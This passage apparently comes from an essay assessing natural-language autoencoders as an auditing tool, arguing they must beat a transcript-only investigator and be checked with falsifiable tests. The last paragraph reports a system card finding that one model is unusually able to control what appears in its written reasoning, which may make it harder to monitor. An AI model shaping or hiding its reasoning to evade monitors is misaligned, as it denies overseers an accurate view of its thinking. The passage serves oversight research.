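Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them. They argue that an open-ended description can suggest a possibility nobody would have thought to ask about, as with the Russian replies. On this view, a description can be useful even if the decoder inferred it from recovered text. The faulty training examples, for instance, were real regardless of what prompted the search for them.

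This is a good defence of using NLAs in audits, but it means they have to be compared with an investigator who reads only the transcript. If that investigator suggests the same hypotheses, the NLA only adds computation. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. One could run the investigator with the real descriptions, with none, and with descriptions taken from similar transcripts, then count how many of its hypotheses pass independent tests in each condition. One can't get these counts from the published cases, because they are selected examples.

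The follow-up test must also be able to prove the hypothesis wrong. A search of the training data or an intervention on the target's activations with suitable controls can do this. A second reading of the same transcript is much weaker evidence, because it may repeat the inference that produced the hypothesis.

Transcripts may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A decoder would be most valuable for such a model if it could reveal what the model leaves out of its written reasoning, but a decoder that only recovers the text would miss the same things as a reader of the transcript.
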